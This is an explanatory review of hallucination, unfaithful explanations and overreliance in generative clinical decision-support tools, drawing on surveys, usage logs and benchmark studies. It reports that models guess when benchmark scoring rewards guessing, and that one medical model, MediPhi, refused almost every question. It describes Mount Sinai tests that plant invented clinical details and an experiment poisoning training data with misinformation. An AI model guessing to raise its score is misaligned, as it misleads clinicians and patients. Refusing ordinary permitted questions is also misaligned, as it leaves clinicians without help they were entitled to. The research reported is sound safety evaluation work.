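# Hallucination, explainability and overreliance in generative AI for clinical decision support

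## Generative decision support and its three hazards

Generative clinical decision support is software that uses a generative AI model to give clinicians suggestions, summaries or answers about a particular patient's care. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write answers in ordinary language. Some doctors use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, while others use a medical product such as OpenEvidence, which searches journals and guidelines and writes an answer with links to them. Doctors use these tools for everyday questions. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays interviews by NBC News, describes a physician who used OpenEvidence to check whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a drug, and another who used it to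 confirm that a spinal fracture called for a CT scan and not an X-ray.

Three things can go wrong with such an answer. It may contain a false statement, the reasons given may not show how the model reached the answer, and the clinician may follow it anyway. For the patient, these are stages of one event, because a false statement changes her care only if the explanation doesn't expose it and the clinician doesn't catch it.

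### An invented consultation

A 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began that morning. The pain is sharp and gets worse when she breathes in, and her ribs hurt when the doctor presses on them. Her pulse is fast, at 108. The triage nurse has typed "muscular?" into the notes. Her record runs to several hundred pages, including a letter about a knee replacement three weeks ago. The doctor opens the hospital's decision-support tool and asks for a summary of the record and a likely diagnosis.

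The summary is six lines long. It correctly lists high blood pressure and an old stomach ulcer. It also lists a normal CT scan of the heart's arteries in 2024, which is not in the record, and it omits the knee replacement. Below the summary, the tool suggests a strained chest muscle and lists three reasons: the pain changes with breathing, pressing on the ribs brings it on, and a recent scan showed healthy arteries. It proposes painkillers and discharge.

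The woman has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal. Recent surgery makes one more likely, and her sharp pain and fast pulse fit the diagnosis. Nothing in the six lines looks odd.

### How it differs from older software

Hospitals had decision support long before LLMs. A rule-based alert fires when a patient's record meets a condition written in advance, such as a new prescription for a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The alert may be wrong or irritating, but it can be wrong only about the condition it covers, and an engineer can read the rule. An image classifier is harder to inspect but just as narrow. One that screens mammograms answers a single question about one kind of image, so a hospital can run it on a few thousand mammograms with known outcomes and count the cancers it misses.

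In ScienceAlert's *A Huge Amount of Doctors Are Already Using AI in Medical Care*, Mark Sujan, a safety scientist at the University of York, argues for caution because generative tools have generic capabilities rather than being developed for one clinical purpose, and because developers keep releasing updates that change how they behave. Traditional safety analysis works out how a given failure would cause harm in a given setting, but with these tools neither the failure nor the setting is fixed.

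A generative tool has no fixed error rate. The same tool may answer a question about potassium and then one about a discharge letter, and how often it errs depends on the question, the wording, the record and the version of the model. A mammogram classifier's error rate can also shift with a new scanner or a different population, but it can be measured again on the same task. For generative tools, even the choice of test questions is a problem. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, point out that physicians ask these tools millions of clinical questions each week, while evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style ones. Their own blinded evaluation uses 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence.

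The other difference is the form of the output. An alert displays its rule, and a classifier typically gives a score or a highlighted patch, but an LLM writes a paragraph of clinical argument that reads just as smoothly when one of its facts is invented. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a review of 21 sources, explains that the models work by predicting patterns in language, so the coherence of an answer does not show that it is accurate.

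### How many clinicians use it

In a January 2026 survey of 1,004 general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom, 52% reported using generative AI in clinical practice (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*). The figure was 25% in the 2025 wave of the same survey (*General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). Blease and colleagues give the rise as 24 percentage points, but the two published percentages differ by 27. The respondents are a convenience sample from an online doctors' network, so the true national share could be quite different.

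Much of this use is paperwork. Half of the users have the software write letters, and 41% have it take notes during the consultation. Fewer use it for decision support. About 28% of users ask for differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that could explain the symptoms), 27% ask about treatment options, and 12% have it summarise earlier records. These are about 14%, 14% and 6% of all the GPs who answered. Among GPs who use generative AI, 47% of locums, who fill in at other doctors' practices, ask it for differential diagnoses, compared with 21% of practice partners, though the locum figure is based on only 66 people. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, on a 2025 survey, also found that 28% of the 597 GPs who named the tasks they used AI for used it for clinical decision-making.

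American figures are higher but need careful reading. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. In the survey report, that figure covers "any awareness or use" and includes 9 percentage points for physicians who were uncertain which AI applications their practice offers; 72% of physicians have at least one application in use. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Chart summaries rose from 12% to 28%, and assistive diagnosis from 12% to 17%. The survey covers AI of every kind, so some of the assistive diagnosis figure may well be image classifiers.

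Unlike surveys, platform logs don't depend on what people remember and admit to. The largest set comes from OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an analysis of these logs, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis alone for 13.9%. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, so doctors often use the tool for subjects they know least about. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. The logs also don't show whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them.

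Much of this use happens outside systems that hospitals have chosen. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 69% of 305 respondents said they put clinical questions to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot through personal access. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany. Most used free applications on their own devices, and they most often asked for a differential diagnosis.

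### Naming the errors

The model's statement about a scan that never took place is a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or that neither the patient's record nor the medical evidence supports. Some authors prefer the term "confabulation". The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) gives a similar definition and an example from outside the clinic. Someone who had learned of a study on tick behaviour asked a generative tool for the paper behind it, and received a complete reference, with known experts as authors, to a paper that did not exist. Heydari and Alavi found no agreed definition of hallucination. Some researchers count only fabricated content, while others include faulty reasoning or a mismatch with the source text, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Under the definition above, the statement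 about the 2024 scan would count as a hallucination even if the woman had happened to have such a scan at another hospital, because nothing in the record supported it.

The missing knee replacement is a content omission, a clinically relevant fact that the output leaves out. Omissions deserve as much attention as fabrications because a summary can mislead even when every line is true. The doctor has no false line to check, so she would have to read the record to find what is missing, even though she used the tool to avoid doing so.

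An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it identifies what drove the model's answer. Suppose that the nurse's "muscular?" tipped the model towards a strain, and that the same record without that word would have produced a different suggestion. The tool's three reasons would still be plausible, but they would not be faithful. A faithful explanation would have pointed to the nurse's note, and the doctor could then have seen that the suggestion restated a colleague's guess. An answer can still be wrong even when its explanation is faithful.

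The remaining terms describe the doctor. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A pulse of 108 sits badly with a strained muscle, and a doctor who lets it go because the suggestion reads well is showing that tendency. It leads to two kinds of mistake. If she sends the woman home with painkillers, she commits an error of commission, which means acting on wrong automated advice. If she never orders the scan that would have found the clot, because nothing on the screen prompted her to, that is an error of omission. (A content omission is a gap in the text; an error of omission is something a person fails to do. Here the gap helped to cause the failure.)

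Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. If a tool correctly suggests a clot and the doctor dismisses it, that is underreliance, and it is just as dangerous for the patient. Both terms depend on whether the output is right, not on how often someone uses the software. A doctor who agrees with a tool 95% of the time is relying on it well if the tool is right in exactly those cases, so readers cannot distinguish good reliance from bad in a study that reports only how often doctors agreed.

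### From false statements to affected patients

A calculation with invented percentages shows how the hazards combine. Suppose doctors use a generative tool in 10,000 consultations, and 3% of the outputs (300) contain a false statement that matters to the patient's care. If 80% of these (240) go unnoticed and doctors act on half of those, 120 patients receive care based on a false statement. Not all of them will be harmed, and the calculation does not count omissions.

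The multiplication is sound because each percentage applies to what the previous step left over, but changing one percentage may change the others. If a better model halved the number of false statements, the 120 patients would become 60 if doctors kept checking as carefully as before. But a doctor who has not seen an error for two months has less reason to read closely than one who catches an error every day. It is still a conjecture that rarer errors make doctors less vigilant, though a reasonable one given how doctors describe their checking. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays from NBC's interviews that most doctors open the sources OpenEvidence cites only when a result is unexpected, although at least one told NBC that he usually does click through. If doctors check only when a result surprises them, they will not check a false statement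 that fits what they already believe.

The explanation also affects the later percentages. It does not change the number of false statements, but a persuasive explanation may lead fewer doctors to notice them and more to act on them. An explanation that revealed the actual basis for the model's output might have the opposite effect. The table varies the invented figures to reflect these possibilities.

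| Per 10,000 consultations | False statements that matter | Unnoticed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 240 (80%) | 120 (50%) |
| Half as many false statements, doctors unchanged | 150 | 120 (80%) | 60 (50%) |
| Half as many, and doctors check less | 150 | 144 (96%) | 72 (50%) |
| Half as many, doctors check less and trust more | 150 | 144 (96%) | 108 (75%) |
| Original rate, persuasive explanation | 300 | 270 (90%) | 162 (60%) |
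| Original rate, explanation that exposes errors | 300 | 150 (50%) | 75 (50%) |

Lower vigilance alone cannot cancel the gain from a better model in this example. If doctors noticed none of the 150 false statements and acted on half of them, 75 patients would be affected, still well below 120. The number would return to 120 only if doctors also acted on 80% of the statements they missed, rather than half.

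Even if nobody changes their behaviour, the percentages may also be linked because doctors may miss more errors in the consultations where the model makes more of them. The trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed said that they needed their own medical knowledge to spot a wrong answer, and several thought that GPs, who cover a broad field and often have no colleague at hand, were more tempted to accept one. Suppose that half of the 10,000 consultations fall within the doctor's expertise, with false statements in 1% and 70% of those unnoticed, and that the other half fall outside it, with 5% and 90%. The simple averages are still 3% and 80%, but 35 false statements now go unnoticed in the first half and 225 in the second. If doctors act on half of them, 130 patients are affected instead of 120. Combining an average error rate from one study with an average detection rate from another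 will therefore understate the number of affected patients whenever the model makes more errors on the questions where doctors are less likely to notice them.

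## How language models produce false clinical statements

An LLM writes an answer from patterns it learned in training and from the text it is given, which includes the doctor's question and whatever parts of the patient's record the software passes on. A false statement can come from any of these sources, or arise when the model combines correct information incorrectly.

### Routes to a false statement

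Suppose a doctor asks how to adjust the dose of an uncommon antifungal for a patient on dialysis. The training text may mention that adjustment in only one or two places, but it contains thousands of adjustments for other drugs, and many of them follow the same patterns, such as halving the dose or doubling the interval between doses. The model produces an answer that follows one of these patterns, so the answer is a guess even if it is correct.

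Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a test in which Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked popular LLMs to describe a medical image that he had deliberately left out. In 18% of cases, the models invented a diagnosis from the patient's age, gender and race instead of asking for the image. When the question concerned a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for roughly 77% of young Black patients. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so the guess follows a real pattern, even though GPT-5 had no X-ray to interpret.

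Vohra's questions also contained a false premise, that an image existed. Clinicians introduce false premises by accident. A doctor who has confused two patients might ask how long a woman should take blood thinners after her stent, when she has never had a stent. A model that accepts the premise will give a duration and may also advise which drugs to combine.

The record may be wrong too. If a clerk files another patient's letter in the woman's notes, and the letter mentions diabetes, a summary will probably list diabetes. A doctor who checks the summary against the record will not catch the error, because the two match. Errors in the training text can spread in a similar way. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training data, at a proportion of only 0.001%. Harmful responses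 to adversarial prompts (those written by testers to provoke a failure) rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

Other errors begin with a misread abbreviation. In medical notes, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. A cardiologist who writes "moderate MS" means mitral stenosis, but a model that summarises the letter alongside years of neurology notes may report multiple sclerosis. Similar drug names can also cause errors. If dictation software confuses hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, which relieves itching, the model may explain why the patient needs a drug she does not take.

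Language models sometimes connect accurate facts incorrectly. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, every six months for three years. That schedule is used for osteoporosis, but oncologists typically give the drug every 3 to 12 weeks and generally stop to reassess by two years. Three of the four experts who rated these answers marked them as incorrect, and only one counted them as hallucinations.

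A model can also get the order of events wrong. Suppose a patient's cough began in February, and in March she started ramipril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes coughing. A model that writes "cough due to ramipril" is correct that she has a cough and takes ramipril, but the drug can't have caused a cough that began before she took it. An MIT-led comparison of 11 models traced many errors to reasoning failures of this kind.

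### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that lacks a fact often guesses instead of saying so because both its training and the tests that developers use reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

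Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Even if every statement in that text were true, the model would still produce false ones, because it cannot always tell a true statement from a false one that looks equally likely. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a sorter. They imagine a test set made up half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random false ones, and they label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The share of the model's own output that is false is then at least

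2 × (share of test statements sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The middle term is small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

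The statements below the threshold help explain the bound. Some true statements fall there because the model has no grounds for rating them above false alternatives. A calibrated model produces below-threshold statements about as often as they appear in the training text. But false statements vastly outnumber true ones below the threshold, so most of the statements the model produces from there are false.

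For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the training text can be used to estimate a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once estimates how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already derived a simpler version of this result, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Some medical facts resemble birthdays. For example, a dangerous interaction between two rarely combined drugs may appear in a single case report. But pharmacology makes such interactions partly predictable, so the theorem applies less closely to them than to birthdays.

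Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common view. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and returns "I don't know" for every other question would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human language poorly.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, often to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess after this stage because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a dose, it can expect 0.6 points for answering and none for declining. Even a 5% chance gives a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank one that has the same knowledge but answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine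 of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank such a reply below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

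p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to decline. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

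| Chance that the answer is right | Ordinary grading (wrong costs 0) | t = 0.5 (wrong costs 1) | t = 0.75 (wrong costs 3) | t = 0.9 (wrong costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model scores best at any stated threshold if it answers only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. Evaluators can test whether a model does this by asking it the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use this scoring rule. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing.

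### Objections to the guessing argument

The mathematical half of the argument applies to models straight out of pretraining, which doctors do not use. Later training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4, and the bound is weak when δ, the calibration error, is large. The half about grading is about incentives. Developers who compete on leaderboards may plausibly end up with models that guess, but Kalai and colleagues support this claim only with a short proof and a survey of benchmarks. An experiment that trained the same model under both scoring rules would show how much of the problem grading causes.

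*Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs, gives a different cause. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a single bad token can skew the ones after it, and the error grows unless the model can backtrack. Kalai and colleagues consider this less important, since people also produce language one word at a time, and their bound applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of language. The two accounts are compatible, because Kalai and colleagues explain why a first false statement appears, while the review explains how it can lead to a whole paragraph of confident argument.

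The scoring rule also doesn't fit medicine well. It gives every wrong answer the same penalty, although mistaking a pulmonary embolism for a strained muscle is far worse than mistaking one harmless rash for another. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme ignores the size of an error, but they consider penalties that match real harm impractical because harm varies with the use and the user. A hospital that buys a tool for one narrow task could probably set a sensible penalty, so this objection applies more to general benchmarks than to local testing. A harder problem is that the rule does not penalize "I don't know", even though a non-answer on a difficult case leaves a doctor without help when she wanted it.

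The argument also does not cover every way a model can produce a false statement. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context outside the question, which would include misreading an abbreviation that only the letter's author could explain. Retrieval supplies missing facts by giving the model source passages to answer from, but they point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. A model that repeats a false entry from a record may not be guessing, since the entry is in its input.

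### The Mount Sinai experiments with planted errors

A group at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York has tested how models respond to false input, and published its first study in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks*, the researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, had physicians validate them, and put one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition into each. They ran the cases through six LLMs, including GPT-4o and, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, DeepSeek-R1. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

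Across 5,400 outputs, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. The preprint gives that range for all the prompting methods, but the range must exclude the runs with a warning, because GPT-4o's rate fell to 23% with one. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes the warning as a one-line caution that the information in the case might be inaccurate. It cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Klang, one of the senior authors, said that it cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the average drop of a third and slightly understates GPT-4o's drop of more than half.

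Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero, so that the models always chose the most probable next word, made no significant difference. The elaborations were therefore not caused by randomness in word choice.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Adding a single cautionary prompt reduced the rate to 7.67% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 can probably recognise an invented detail in most cases, but usually does so only when the prompt raises the possibility. A caution might also make a model treat genuine details, such as a rare test, as doubtful, which these percentages do not measure. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its results may not hold for the models that have since replaced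 it.

These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because every case contained a planted falsehood. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the August 2025 test as not mimicking the real world because of its "intentional misrepresentation". That is fair, since doctors do not normally ask about invented diseases. However, they do ask about scans that belong to a different patient, and a model may find a real test attached to the wrong patient harder to spot than a nonsense term.

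The group's third study, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in February 2026, came closer to ordinary records. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* gives the fullest account of the design. Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. One note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 examples of health misinformation from public forums and a set of invented cases that physicians had checked. They put all of this to 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the figures as nine models and more than a million prompts.)

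In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that models given a neutral prompt accepted the false recommendation in 46.1% of discharge notes but the false claim in only 8.9% of Reddit posts. The prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so they missed nearly half of the planted recommendations even when told to look for errors. A tool that only summarises discharge letters has no such instruction and may well repeat false recommendations more often. GPT-4o's results also suggest that the instruction matters. It accepted 10.6% of false statements in this study but elaborated on 53% of the invented details in the earlier one, where the standard prompt did not mention errors. The two studies used different material, so the instruction may not account for the whole gap.

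Klang explains that models treat confident medical language as true by default. The gap between notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the false claims differed. Many rebuttals of popular myths, such as the use of rectal garlic, are available online, and a model may have learned them, but there are none for a recommendation that two physicians invented for one discharge note. The invented cases are also evidence against a simple effect of clinical style, since models seldom accepted the false claims in them. The amount of true and relevant text around the one false line in a discharge note may matter more.

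Better evidence comes from prompts that changed only the framing of a claim. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed them. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* gives an example in which the user claims to be a senior clinician and asks whether a recommendation is correct. A warning that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences also raised acceptance. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because "many people support this" is a familiar way to introduce a myth. Because of the effect of authority, a model may be less likely to correct a doctor's mistaken belief the more confidently she states it in her question.

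Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the values set during training) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Dennstädt reports that some models built specifically for medicine did markedly worse than GPT-4o. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

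## How often false statements occur, and how this is measured

Published hallucination rates for medical text range from about 1% to more than 60%. Some of this variation comes from differences in model quality, but much of it comes from how researchers measure the rate. They differ in what they count, what they check it against, who judges whether it is false, and whether they give dangerous errors more weight than harmless ones.

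### Building a rate

Suppose a tool writes five notes for each of 20 hospital stays, or 100 notes in all. Each note has 30 sentences, and each sentence makes two claims. Reviewers find 60 false claims, spread across 45 sentences, 25 notes and 13 stays. In 10 of the notes, a false claim could change the patient's treatment. These invented figures give five different error rates.

| What the researchers count | With an error | Total | Rate |
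|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 60 | 6,000 | 1% |
| Sentences | 45 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Notes with an error that could change treatment | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Notes with any error | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| Hospital stays | 13 | 20 | 65% |

All five are correct. A developer comparing two prompts will probably count claims or sentences, because each note then provides many data points. A doctor about to sign a note needs the rate per note.

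Whether a statement counts as false also depends on what it is checked against. Researchers usually check a note against the transcript or the record, and an answer to a medical question against a guideline, an answer key or an expert's opinion. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take a drug twice a day when the guideline dose is once a day. A note that records "twice a day" is correct when checked against the transcript but wrong when checked against the guideline.

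The choice of test questions can almost entirely determine the measured hallucination rate. The planted-error tests described above are one example. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes another, a hallucination test with 260 prompts. The researchers chose 131 of these because they made the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time. A newer model's result on those 131 prompts shows how many of its predecessors' failures it repeats, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would hallucinate on ordinary questions. The test also defines hallucination broadly, with seven categories that include failing to follow instructions.

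### Errors in consultation notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments in which GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations. The experiments mostly varied the prompt or the workflow, and produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two per note, by comparing each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and marked an omission wherever the note left out a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

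The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. They classed 82 as fabrications, 56 as negations (the note contradicts what someone said in the consultation), 33 as errors of context and 20 as errors of causality, such as attributing a symptom to a drug when nobody in the consultation had.

Asgari and colleagues also classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major. They then rated the likely harm from the major errors on a five-level scale modelled on medical-device certification, which considers both how bad an injury would be and how many patients it would affect. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that tells colleagues and patients what to do next. The paper reports 21% in the plan, 10.5% in the assessment and 5.2% in the symptoms. Those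 percentages fit a total of 191, not 84, so the plan must have contained about 40 of the 84 major hallucinations, or nearly half.

The doctors marked 1,712 omissions, which Asgari and colleagues report as a rate of 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Many of those sentences were presumably greetings and small talk that no note should contain. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The average note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, about nine times as many, although the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate.

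Asgari and colleagues argue that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, because 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. That holds for any single error, but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A doctor who used these notes would therefore have encountered major omissions more than three times as often as major hallucinations.

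### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance of containing a hallucination, and an error in one sentence makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. For a 60-sentence note, it is 59%. The average note in the study had 29 sentences, so the first figure is close to what the doctors should have seen if the assumption of independence were right.

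Hallucinated sentences probably don't occur independently of one another. A model that invents a penicillin allergy in the history may well advise against penicillin in the plan, so one invention produces two false sentences. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer notes. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have been spread over 191 notes (42% of the total), but if every affected note had three, only 64 notes (14%) would contain any.

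The hallucinations were also clustered by experiment. One experiment, in which the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations (28%) from 25 of the 450 notes. Without that experiment, and assuming its notes were of average length, the rate falls to about 1.1% per sentence, and the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one hallucination falls to about 29%. The experiments also reused the same 25 transcripts, so a confusing passage in one transcript could have caused the same error many times. The 450 notes therefore provide less information than notes from 450 different patients would.

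The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad prompts, so it does not describe any one product. The best two prompts did far better. Over 25 notes, one produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues compare this favourably with an earlier study of notes written by people, which found about one error and four omissions per note. The comparison is encouraging but favours the software, because the researchers picked these prompts after seeing how they performed on the same 25 transcripts and did not report a test on new ones. They were also evaluating prompts for their own product. With so few notes, a fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1, which the paper reports as a 75% reduction, could easily be due to chance.

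### Eleven models on the same tests

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), the MIT-led comparison that traced many errors to faulty reasoning, tested 11 models on seven tasks and scored each response as a whole. An earlier version of the paper took its seven tasks from a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three test reasoning by asking the model to judge whether a suggested answer is right, notice when none of the options is correct, and recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test recall, for example by asking for the title of a paper from its identification number in PubMed, a database of medical research. These numbers follow no pattern, and a doctor has little reason to ask a model to remember them. A poor score on the recall tasks therefore shows that a model tends to guess, but it doesn't predict how often the model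 will be wrong about a patient.

The median share of responses containing a hallucination was 23.4% for the seven general-purpose models and 48.7% for the four medically specialised models. The paper's test statistic implies that the general-purpose model had the lower rate in 27 of the 28 possible pairings between the two groups. The difference is clear for these 11 models, but it does not show that medical training makes a model worse, because specialised models are often smaller and built on older base models. In the earlier version of the comparison, two of the three specialised models had only 13 billion parameters.

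A fairer test compares the same model with and without medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* does this for the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and the general model it was built from. Three physicians rated the answers to each question, and they reported an inaccuracy in 15.4% of their ratings for MedGemma, compared with 18.5% for the general model. Medical training seems to have helped a little. In the Kim comparison, specialised models such as MedGemma still scored only 28.6% to 61.9%. A hospital choosing between a small medical model and a large general one should therefore not assume that the medical model is safer.

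Asking a model to reason step by step before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons that Kim and colleagues ran. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. In Asgari and colleagues' fact-list experiment, however, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235 when a chain-of-thought prompt replaced a single-step prompt. The tasks may explain the difference. On a test question, the intermediate steps give the model a chance to notice a contradiction. In the note-writing experiment, the model wrote from the list of facts, so any mistake in the list could pass into the note. One experiment on 25 transcripts can't confirm this explanation, but it shows that a gain on test questions may not carry over to summaries.

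Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. Heydari and Alavi advise caution because the figure comes from a single study and dataset. It is also unclear how reliably reviewers can sort errors this way. For example, a false date in a timeline could come from a reasoning failure or a misreading, and the text of the answer is often consistent with both.

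Kim and colleagues also report a survey of 70 clinicians, in which 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The survey is weaker than it sounds because, according to the earlier version, only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. Seventy of the 75 completed the survey. Respondents encountered hallucinations most often in literature reviews.

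No whole number of people out of 70 gives 91.8%, so some respondents must have skipped the question. The 84.7% matches 50 out of 59. In the earlier version, 59 people rated the impact of hallucinations on a five-point scale, and 50 of them chose something above "no impact", including 22 who called it low. If the published figure comes from that question, "capable of causing patient harm" is a strong reading of it. The survey also cannot give a hallucination rate, because it asked whether people had ever seen one, and most regular users eventually will.

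### Evidence support in GPT-5's assessments

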